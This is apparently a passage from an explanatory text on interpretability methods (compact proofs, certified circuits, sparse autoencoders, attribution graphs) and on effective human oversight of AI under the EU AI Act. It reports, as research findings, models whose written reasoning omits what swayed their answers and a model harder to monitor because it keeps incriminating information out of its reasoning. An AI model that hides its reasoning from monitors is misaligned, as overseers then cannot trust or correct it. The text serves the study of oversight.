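Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer takes a sequence of *tokens* as input. In a language model, tokens are words or parts of words, but here each token is a single number. Each network gives the 64 possible answers a score and returns the answer with the highest score. On average, the networks answered correctly for 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences.

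They do this mainly through *attention*, which gives each token a weight and passes on a weighted average. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. For the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7, practically all the weight falls on 50. For 50, 49, 49, 49, only 53 per cent does. The network then turns the weighted average into scores, so 50 should get the highest score by a wide margin in the first sequence but a narrow one in the second. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The last number also has a small effect on the scores that bypasses attention.

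The algorithm is therefore roughly "look at the largest number and copy it". Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 8,000.

### Two ways to prove the accuracy

Each proof has two parts. One is a calculation that takes the network's weights and returns a percentage. The other is a mathematical argument that any network of this design is at least as accurate as the percentage calculated from its weights. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

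The simplest calculation runs the network on every input. With v possible numbers and k positions, there are v^k inputs, here 64⁴ = 16,777,216. Gross says this takes a minute to a minute and a half (*Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan 2025). The result is exact, and nobody has to understand the network to get it. But for sequences of 20 numbers, this method would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

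A shorter proof groups the inputs. Its cost grows with v³ instead of v^k, so Gross and colleagues call it *cubic*. It works as follows:

1. The program computes tables of how much weight each number attracts and how much each number adds to each score.
2. It fixes the largest number, the last number and how many of the other positions hold smaller numbers.
3. For each smaller number, it tests a simplified sequence in which that number fills all of those positions, assuming the worst possible order.
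4. It counts a sequence as correct if all the smaller numbers in it passed their tests.

Step 4 is valid because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them repeated. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 7, and two other positions hold numbers below 50. The program runs 50 tests, one for each number from 0 to 49. If all 50 pass, it confirms 3 × 50 × 50 = 7,500 sequences, since the largest number can be in any of three positions. If only 45 pass, it confirms 3 × 45 × 45 = 6,075 and counts the other 1,425 as wrong, although the network may get many of them right.

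The program needs 178,816 tests instead of almost 17 million runs, and each test takes little compute because it reuses the tables. It proves an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent on average. The networks get about 13,000 sequences wrong, but the proof leaves almost 790,000 unconfirmed.

Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention favours larger numbers. They put all numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the worst about the group as a whole. This table compares some of the strategies, with rounded figures for cost and free numbers:

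| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, cruder sums | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The "cruder sums" lose accuracy in the same way as the verifier that did not track that two scores belonged to the same applicant. Suppose two quantities depend on the same number. For one value they are 10 and about −8, and for another 0 and about 2. Their sum is always about 2, but a program that adds their separate minimums gets about −8. The better strategy moves the predictable part of the second quantity into the first before taking the minimums. To know where this helps, the researchers had to know which parts of the network vary little.

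### What 102 strategies showed

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: running every input, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic ones. They also tested these strategies on 604 more networks. Most of the networks handled sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and some used 128 possible numbers. For sequences of 20, the cubic strategy proved an accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. They also left fewer *free numbers*, the values someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions. Without any assumptions, one needs 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion values. Gross and colleagues treat a low count as a sign of understanding and conclude that shorter proofs require more understanding. This is partly true by construction, because having to check more combinations one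 by one both raises the count and lengthens the proof.

The evidence on faithfulness is more independent. Some proof strategies treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for networks where this assumption was closer to the truth. For the strategy with the clearest trend, how closely the assumption held explained 41 per cent of the variation in tightness between networks in the main experiment, and between 22 and 42 per cent in the others.

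### Small errors that add up

In these networks, attention depends almost entirely on the size of the numbers. The strongest pattern in the attention table is about 600 times as strong as the next one, and the rest looks like noise. But the table is the product of four matrices, and the shortest proofs have to avoid multiplying them out. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting bound useless.

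For example, suppose 10,000 errors each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically around 1, but in the worst case it is 100. A proof that does not examine the signs has to allow for 100, and examining them all is the long calculation that the proof was meant to avoid.

Multiplying out the matrices of one small transformer takes a manageable amount of computation. Larger networks have non-linear steps such as ReLU between the matrices, and Gross told Filan that a program would have to consider all the ways these steps could interact. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable explanation of why the errors stay small.

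One remedy is to retrain the network so that it contains less noise. Another is to give up worst-case proof for the noisy parts and check a random sample of their values instead. The Alignment Research Center, which supported the work, pursues a related idea in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It wants to verify networks using explanations that are mathematical objects instead of sentences. Gross thinks that with this approach one could prove what the structured parts do and estimate the rest as if it were random. An auditor would then get an estimate instead of a guarantee, and the estimate could be wrong if someone had chosen the weights to mislead her.

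### From arithmetic to language

Later projects applied compact proofs to networks that do clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, and to networks that combine elements of other mathematical groups. The clock networks contain a layer of ReLU units. Each unit in effect computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and together the units approximate an integral that gives the right answer. For a substantial fraction of the networks trained on groups, the proved accuracy was close to the actual accuracy. All of these are small networks trained on mathematical exercises for which the researchers know the correct algorithms in advance.

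In March 2025, Gross described to Filan a project he had begun about four weeks earlier on a small language model. A second network rewrites the model's internal values as a list of features, and the proof covers the features and how each pair interacts instead of every text. He thought the bounds would almost certainly be useless unless there were nearly as many features as texts, so he planned to skip the full proof and use the size of the interactions to find where the list of features is incomplete.

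### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross told Filan that the work began as a search for proofs and turned into a way to grade explanations. One argument for grading them this way is that a proof must allow for the worst case in any part the researcher has not explained, so those parts earn no credit. The grade is also hard to cheat, because a program can check the length and bound of a proof supplied by a language model, whereas people can hardly tell whether the model has labelled another network's neurons correctly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that the method works for mechanistic explanations from any source and rewards accuracy and simplicity together.

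But a proof's length and the accuracy bound it proves are separate numbers, and nothing determines how much accuracy a shorter proof is worth. Running the model on half of the inputs can prove an accuracy of up to 50 per cent, so a proof shows understanding only if it proves a better bound with the same amount of computation. Among the strategies in the table, the cubic proof gives a much tighter bound, while the sub-cubic one is 16 times shorter, and length and bound alone cannot determine which shows more understanding.

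The bound can also change when the understanding doesn't. One strategy simplified the effect of the last number and proved an accuracy of 0.0003 per cent. With a better general method for bounding the leftover errors, the same simplification gave 63.3 per cent. The researchers had improved their algebra but knew no more about what the network does. They would probably reply that a weak bound shows they don't understand why the errors do not add up. That is a real gap, but it is different from not knowing which algorithm the network uses.

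A network that has memorised a random answer for each input has no short proof, because even someone who knows everything about it has to list every answer. Proof length is therefore useful for comparing two accounts of the same network, but not for comparing how well people understand two different networks.

A short proof with a tight bound is good evidence that its author knows something true about the network, but a long proof or one with a loose bound is poor evidence that the author lacks such knowledge. Even a short proof, like other certificates, need not explain anything to the auditor who checks it. Gross and colleagues also report that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

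For the AI Act, the proved percentage might be more useful than the proof's length. A provider could report it as the accuracy figure that Article 13 requires, and it would cover inputs that no test had tried. The auditor could give more weight to dangerous inputs, because the proofs bound each group of inputs separately. She would have to accept that the proofs ignore rounding and that the general argument exists only on paper. The specification is again the harder problem, because "the largest number" fully specifies this model's task, while a specification for hiring would be incomplete.

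### Circuits that a verifier has checked

Instead of explaining a whole network, researchers often look for a *circuit*, the part of it that is responsible for a particular behaviour. A discovery program typically removes components one at a time, sets them to fixed values such as zero, and keeps them out if the output stays nearly the same. It usually checks this on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier instead and offer three kinds of guarantee:

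- *Input robustness* means that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input within a distance ε of the chosen examples.
- *Patching robustness* means that, for the chosen examples, the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's whatever values the removed components take, as long as inputs from a given range could produce those values.
- *Minimality* means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous.

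To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs, much as it bounded the margin between two classes for the tumour.

A circuit can be minimal in a stronger or weaker sense. Suppose a network adds up three components whose outputs are y, x and −x. Removing x or −x alone changes the sum, so a program that tries removing one component at a time could keep all three, even though y alone gives the same output. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass through the components avoids this problem if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Under a technical condition, this holds when the circuit has both kinds of robustness and the range for patching includes the range for inputs. The resulting circuit may still not be the smallest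 possible one, which takes much longer to find.

They tested the method on image networks, with one circuit for each of 100 batches of examples. The following results are for input robustness:

| Images | Components, sampling | Components, verifier | Time with verifier | Sampled circuits that were robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes | 19% |
| Small colour photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes | 47% |
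| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes | 28% |
| Runways | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes | 10% |

Sampling took less than a second. All the verified circuits were robust, as expected, because the program removes a component only after a successful proof. More importantly, most circuits found by sampling failed on inputs close to their own examples, and one to three more components were enough to prevent this. The method has the same limits on network size as the verifier it uses.

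### Circuits that survive a change of examples

A circuit can also depend on which examples the researcher happened to choose. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing discovery program 1,000 times, each time on a random selection of the examples. For images, they delete each example with a probability p of 0.6. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, here 95 per cent. If it appears in fewer than 5 per cent, they certify that it does not belong. Otherwise they abstain and leave it out. They state that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, the certified decisions stay the same after up to r changes to the examples, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

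r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With these settings, r is 1. An added image can affect a run only if it survives the deletion, which happens 40 per cent of the time. It can therefore lower a component's share by at most 40 percentage points, so a share above 95 per cent stays above 55 per cent.

The calculation shows only that a component in the circuit will still appear in most runs after a single change, which is a weaker guarantee than the theorem's. Suppose a component appears in every run that doesn't include a certain image. It appears in 100 per cent of runs before someone adds that image and 60 per cent afterwards. Because 60 per cent is below the threshold, this one change removes the component from the circuit.

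The method scales much better than verification because it never analyses the network itself. Anani and colleagues reused intermediate results to keep the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single discovery run. They applied the method to ResNet-101, a large image network, and to GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. For ordinary photographs, the certified circuits contained 34 per cent of ResNet-101's components and classified 95 per cent of the images correctly. The best uncertified circuits contained 70 per cent of the components and classified 83 per cent correctly. On three language tasks, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, both kinds of circuit were 100 per cent accurate, but the certified ones had 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections.

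On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits reached 94 per cent accuracy and the full network 7 per cent. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept, such as "crocodile", without misleading cues. However, they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100 per cent. A circuit that is right where the network is nearly always wrong also doesn't explain the network faithfully, so it can't show an overseer why the system missed a crocodile.

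Guarantees against more changes require deleting more examples. At r = 59, the largest value Anani and colleagues report, each run has to leave out more than 98 per cent of the examples, so the method needs a large set to start with. The certificate also depends on the discovery program, since wrong components will pass if the program picks them every time.

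## A language model whose interpretation changes under a paraphrase

A circuit shows which parts of a language model produce a behaviour, but not what those parts represent. Single neurons are hard to label because each responds to many unrelated inputs. Researchers therefore often train a second network, an *interpretable replacement network*, to imitate part of the model using units that are easier to label, and interpret that network instead. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests how well such interpretations hold up when someone rephrases the input.

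### A second network with labelled features

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. In GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers, and each of the 12 layers updates them twice by adding to them. First, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) processes each token separately. Researchers can usually see from the attention weights which tokens the model combines, but the MLP is much harder to interpret.

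The model has to represent far more than 768 concepts with these 768 numbers, so it stores many of them as overlapping combinations of the numbers. Suppose a layer had only two numbers and used (1, 0) for laboratories, (0, 1) for offices and (0.6, 0.8) for growing bacteria. The values (3, 4) could then mean three parts laboratory and four parts office, or five parts growing bacteria. A replacement network is trained to represent the values with few active units, called *features*, so it would tend to use the single feature for growing bacteria instead of the two for laboratories and offices.

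Ladner and Althoff study two kinds of replacement network:

- A *sparse autoencoder* converts the residual stream into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and reconstructs the original numbers from it. The one for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active for a given word in layer 6.
- A *transcoder* receives the same input as the MLP and tries to reproduce the MLP's output. This is harder, because it has to imitate a computation instead of copying its input.

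Another language model then reads texts that activate a feature and summarises them in a label, such as "mold growth and health implications". An overseer who reads the labels relies on two approximations, because the features may not match the model and the labels may not match the features.

### From a pathogen to a workplace

The paper's main example is the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features in Google's model Gemma 2 2B have biological labels. A safety auditor who saw these labels might suspect that the user wants to grow a pathogen, and block the request. When a synonym replaces one word in the paper's opening figure, the features suggest "workplace culture" instead, and the auditor lets the request through.

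The appendix describes a weaker result. Ladner and Althoff took the region of internal values spanned by the sentence and its paraphrases, such as one with "somebody" instead of "someone". They searched this region for a point where the four biological features were as weak as possible. There, all four had dropped out of the top eight. The features that replaced them had labels such as "accountability & responsibility (professional)" and "research methodologies & data analysis", which the figure summarizes as a workplace.

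The example shows that a small change to the model's internal values can remove the warning. It does not show that typing "somebody" removes it, because the changed values need not correspond to any sentence. A user who can only type might never find a wording that produces them.

### Five model families and three strengths of paraphrase

For the main experiment, Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia and chose a target word with many meanings in each. They changed only the words before the target, because these models read from left to right, and used three strengths of paraphrase:

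- *Minor*: a synonym replaces one word.
- *Medium*: synonyms replace all the content words before the target.
- *Major*: a language model rephrases the sentence but keeps the target word.

They compared the 20 strongest features before and after the change. The overlap is the number of features that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If 10 of the 20 stay, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the overlap in each model's worst layer, and the last column gives the average over all layers:

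| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major | Major, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
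| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the least stable of the nine networks, roughly eight or nine of the 20 features remain after one word is replaced with a synonym, and about two remain after a full rephrasing. The other networks keep roughly 11 to 16 features after one synonym. The transcoder is more stable than the autoencoder for GPT-2 but less stable for Gemma 2.

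These figures also come from a search for bad points, which may have missed worse ones, so the true minimum for the region could be lower. But the region is a box in which every internal value can vary independently. If one paraphrase gives the values (1, 5) and another gives (3, 2), the box also contains (1, 2) and (3, 5), which neither paraphrase produces. Real paraphrases may therefore leave more features in place than the table suggests. An overseer would mainly want to know how many features stay in place after ordinary rewording, which a provider could measure without a search.

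### Bounding the gap between the two networks

A high overlap does not prove that a replacement network is faithful. A network that always activated the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap of 1, whatever the model did. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how far the replacement network's output is from the values it is supposed to reproduce. They call the network *δ-equivalent* to the model on a region if, for every point h in the region and every position i in the list of numbers:

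autoencoder: |hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ

transcoder: |MLP(h)ᵢ − TC(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ

To prove this, they use a verifier to bound the difference between the two networks, much as Hadad and colleagues did for circuits. The program searches for the smallest bound δ it can prove. It starts at 100, halves δ after each successful proof and doubles it after each failure, then narrows the range between a δ it proved and one it couldn't. A separate attack searches for a point where the networks differ by a large amount. The true maximum difference lies between the largest difference the attack finds and the smallest bound the verifier proves.

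For the autoencoder in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median limits were 0.055 and 0.225 for minor paraphrases, and 0.19 and 1.9 for major ones. The range for major paraphrases is so wide partly because this autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features, and the verifier typically could not determine whether 131,037 of them would be kept. The calculation takes a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

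In GPT-2, the gap grows in the later layers. The verifier's conservative estimates cannot be the only reason, because the differences the attack finds also grow. Ladner and Althoff think the replacement networks for the later layers are arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

Each proof covers a single layer and starts from internal values recorded there. To cover the whole model, the verifier would have to show that every possible output of one layer lies within the region assumed for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the regions are still about five times too small, so no proof yet connects the labels in a late layer to every paraphrase a user could type.

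### What training for verification achieves

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2. The new training penalises the size of the set of errors the autoencoder could make in the region, instead of only its error on the original sentence. This reduced the median proven bound by about 90 per cent and the number of active features from 74 to 14. Having fewer active features makes the interpretation easier to read, but the retrained autoencoder reconstructs unchanged sentences slightly less well.

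The remaining bound is large, with a median of about 50 in the paper's comparison of training settings. The paraphrases' values, though, typically lay within 0.7 of the middle of the box. The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound, but nobody has proved that it is. For a much smaller box, with a radius of 0.01, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30.

Only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stay in the top 20. The program tests this by calculating the lowest and highest value each feature can take in the region. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. The program doesn't check whether the competing features can all be high at the same time, so some of the remaining 17 or 18 may stay as well.

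Ladner and Althoff think the model itself may explain why so few features provably stay under a paraphrase. GPT-2's most likely next word changes for 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful interpretation should change when the model's computation does. This is plausible, but the predicted word stays the same for the other 79 per cent. The computation may still change in those cases, because a model can arrive at the same word in different ways. When the labels change, an overseer therefore cannot tell whether the model's computation changed or the labels are wrong.

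Even a perfectly faithful replacement network could miss a dangerous concept. Ladner and Althoff point out that the concept goes unobserved if the network has no feature for it.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic studies its own, much larger Claude models with experiments instead of proofs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* on a smaller model with 18 layers. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With 10 million features in place of the MLPs, the model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. To leave out easy cases, they tested only those where the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident.

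This match is too poor to explain individual answers, so they correct the replacement for each prompt by adding back the errors it made on that prompt and holding attention fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the model's output, but only because they built it to. It may still respond differently from the model if anything changes, which would mean it reaches the output by a different mechanism.

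They draw the result as an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters. Full graphs can have millions of connections, so a program prunes them, typically removing nine-tenths of the features and other nodes. This reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

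In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To learn why the model invented an answer, an investigator would have to find out what suppressed these features. The standard graph omits the suppressed features because it shows only active ones.

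Ameisen and colleagues test faithfulness by switching off a feature in the original model and checking whether later features respond as the graph predicts. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they made the same change to the corrected replacement and the original model, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer. An overseer should therefore trust a single step in a graph more than a long chain of them.

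The researchers also describe cases where the graph is of little use. When the model correctly picks 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it copied the letter of the correct option, but not how it recognised that option as correct. The model did this through attention, which the method does not explain. In another case, the model refused a request to write password-stealing software that had been disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost everything the graph showed for the scrambled words was unexplained error, so it could not show what in the request had led to the refusal.

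Labeling features was difficult even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check a feature against every possible sum. They had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect it to be harder to distinguish dozens of slightly different features for refusing a request.

### Changing a thought to test it

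*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the *Jacobian lens*, a method that does not need a trained replacement network. It uses a thousand sample texts to calculate how a small change in a layer's internal values affects the words the model produces then or later. For a new prompt, the lens ranks the words that the layer's current values dispose the model to say.

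When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

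The component for "ant" might have contained some of the answer "6". To rule this out, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals worked best in earlier layers, and swapping the answers worked best in later ones. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to work out the number.

Another experiment shows that a word can appear on the list without affecting the model's output. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared on the list whatever the task was. When the researchers swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Of these two tasks, only naming the author relied on the listed word. Likewise, an overseer who sees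 "gender" on such a list for a job applicant would not know whether it affected the recommendation until someone tried swapping it.

These experiments are good evidence for the cases tested, but they don't provide a bound like δ for untested cases. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would split "prompt injection" into two unrelated words. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens could help flag suspicious behaviour, but they don't call it sufficient for monitoring. If training reinforces a harmful habit often enough, the habit might become automatic, like the fluent Spanish, and bypass the representations that the lens shows.

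### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models now write a *chain of thought* before they answer. Anyone can read it, which makes it the most convenient explanation for an overseer who has a minute per case. But the text is also an output of the model, and it may leave out what determined the answer.

Researchers test this by asking a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention it in a 2025 study by Anthropic. For some types of hint, their reasoning was faithful in as few as 25 per cent of cases.

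*Lie to Me*, a replication from March 2026, gives higher figures, but they depend on how faithfulness is measured. A language model acting as judge rated 69.7 per cent of the reasoning as faithful, while a mostly automatic search for key phrases, backed by a smaller model, gave 82.6 per cent. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to the tested model's tendency to agree with people. A provider that reports a single faithfulness rate should therefore also say how it decided what counts as mentioning a hint.

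The study also found that models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. This comparison relied on keywords, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, a provider that shows overseers only the final answer and a short justification withholds the more informative text.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, based on tests with three small open models, that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to the hint test, because every short explanation leaves something out, and an incomplete account need not be false. However, such an account does not help an overseer much if it omits what changed the result. Suppose an applicant's file includes a note from her manager that says "not convinced", and this sways a language model towards rejecting her. If the written reasoning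 mentions only her lack of a certificate, every sentence in it may be true, but the recruiter will not realise that the system has merely repeated the manager's opinion.

Mentioning the hint does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is faithful either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites research in which models' internal values suggested that the answer was fixed early, but the models kept writing as if it were still undecided.

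OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it controls its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### What a provider could truthfully tell the recruiter

Suppose the logistics company replaces its points formula with a language model that reads applications and recommends whom to interview. The recruiter sees the recommendation, a paragraph of reasoning and a few concept labels taken from inside the model. The provider's instructions could include a notice like this, with illustrative figures:

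"The system wrote the reasoning itself and may have left out something that affected the recommendation. In tests, we added misleading notes to applications. When a note changed the recommendation, the reasoning mentioned the note in 70 of 100 cases. The concept labels come from a second network that imitates part of the system. When we reworded applications without changing their content, an average of 12 of the 20 strongest labels stayed the same. A concept may have affected the recommendation even if its label is missing."

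Such a notice would be useful under Article 13. The provider could add results from swap experiments on similar applications. If it has a proven bound, it should name the layer and the range of changes the proof covers. The provider could not truthfully claim that the paragraph or the labels show why the system rejected a particular applicant.

The provider can offer firmer evidence by running the system again. If the recommendation changes in 18 of 20 runs with the nine-month gap removed from an application, but in none of 20 runs with the original, the recruiter knows that the gap matters for this applicant, though this counterfactual doesn't explain why. The provider can also reword the covering letter without changing its content. If that alone changes the recommendation, the recruiter has a good reason to disregard it and read the application herself. The extra runs take computing time,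 so the provider might do them only for applicants the system proposes to reject.

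## People who oversee an AI system, and how to test whether they can

Even if the provider tells the recruiter truthfully how far to trust the system, she may still let its mistakes through. She may be tired, or her manager may expect her to keep pace with the software. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to oversee a system effectively. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, as Article 14 does, and derive four conditions:

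- *Causal power* means that she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- *Epistemic access* means that she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
- *Self-control* means that she can decide on any action open to her and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions* means that she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

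What an overseer needs depends on the system she oversees. A factory robot needs a stop button, while for a system that ranks applicants, it may be enough that she can disregard the ranking and report the problem.

### What an explication can give an overseer

Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer. Two of them concern explications, namely how understandable the system is and how readable its inputs and outputs are. Both serve epistemic access and none of the other three conditions. The logistics company could therefore give its recruiter a perfect explication and still leave her unable to do the job:

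| Condition | How the recruiter could lack it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The mail program sends the rejection before she opens the case | A program that holds the letter until she decides |
| Epistemic access | She sees the score but not that the system misread a date | An explication, or training on known errors |
| Self-control | She is on her 300th application of the day | Shorter shifts and more varied work |
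| Fitting intentions | Her bonus depends on filling posts quickly | A separate person for oversight |

An explication can even do harm if reading it takes up most of the minute she has. Rules meant to make her careful can also backfire. If she has to file a report when she overturns a proposal but not when she confirms one, she has a reason to confirm.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. It follows that a recruiter who cannot tell when the system is wrong is not morally responsible for missing its errors. This is hard to reconcile with Hermanns's own account of the law, in which the overseer is responsible for the system's errors. The paper warns, however, that legal and moral responsibility can differ.

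The list in Article 14 covers the first three conditions fairly well but has little on intentions. It also mentions the system's output but not its input, even though a recruiter has to look at the CV to find a misread date.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) instead defines oversight as effective if human involvement has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". It also considers it wrong to assume that operators know what to do, are able to do it and will have fitting intentions. A recruiter could seem to meet all four conditions without improving outcomes, so someone has to measure the outcomes.

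### Catching errors and overturning correct decisions

The number of errors a recruiter catches is, on its own, a poor measure of her oversight, because she would catch every error by overturning every proposal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore describe oversight with *signal detection theory*, a method for studying how well people distinguish a signal from noise. It separates an overseer's *sensitivity*, how well she tells wrong decisions from right ones, from her *response bias*, how readily she overturns decisions of either kind.

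Suppose the logistics company's system proposes 1,000 rejections and 50 of them are wrong. The recruiter reviews them all, once without explanations and once, with a fresh memory, with them. (The figures are illustrative.)

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections she overturns, out of 50 | 30 | 35 |
| Right rejections she overturns, out of 950 | 95 | 190 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.37 |
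| Wrong decisions after her review | 115 | 205 |

The theory assumes that each case looks more or less suspicious to her, and that she overturns every case above a certain threshold. Right and wrong decisions each form a bell curve of suspiciousness, and the two curves have the same width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′:

d′ = z(share of wrong decisions overturned) − z(share of right decisions overturned)

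The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Without explanations, d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. Someone who overturned cases at random would have a d′ of 0.

With explanations, the recruiter catches 35 errors, five more than before, but she is worse at telling wrong rejections from correct ones. The explanations have mostly made her more suspicious of all rejections. Without them, she could have caught 35 errors by lowering her threshold for overturning a rejection, and she would then have overturned about 148 correct rejections instead of 190.

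In both cases, the recruiter's review leaves more wrong decisions than the 50 the system made. It may still be worthwhile, because overturning a right rejection leads to an unnecessary interview, while missing a wrong rejection means an applicant loses her chance of the job. Without explanations, the company holds about three unnecessary interviews for each error the recruiter catches. With explanations, she catches five more errors, but the company holds 19 more unnecessary interviews for each of them.

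An explication raises her sensitivity only if it looks different for right and wrong decisions. "Nine-month gap in employment" looks the same whether the gap is real or the system misread a date. If the explication also shows the CV line from which the system inferred the gap, she can compare the two. If misread dates cause 20 of the 50 errors, she might catch 18 of these and her usual 60 per cent of the other 30, for a total of 36. If she still overturns only 95 right rejections, d′ rises to 1.86.

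She could also review fewer cases. Sterz and colleagues suggest tools that select outputs for review, and the fairness monitor for doctoral applicants could serve as one. If a tool picks out 100 proposals that contain 30 of the 50 errors, and her rates stay as they were without explanations, she overturns 18 wrong rejections and 7 right ones. This leaves 39 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if nobody reviewed anything. But nobody looks at the other 20 errors, so she catches 18 instead of 30.

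### Professionals who choose between applicants

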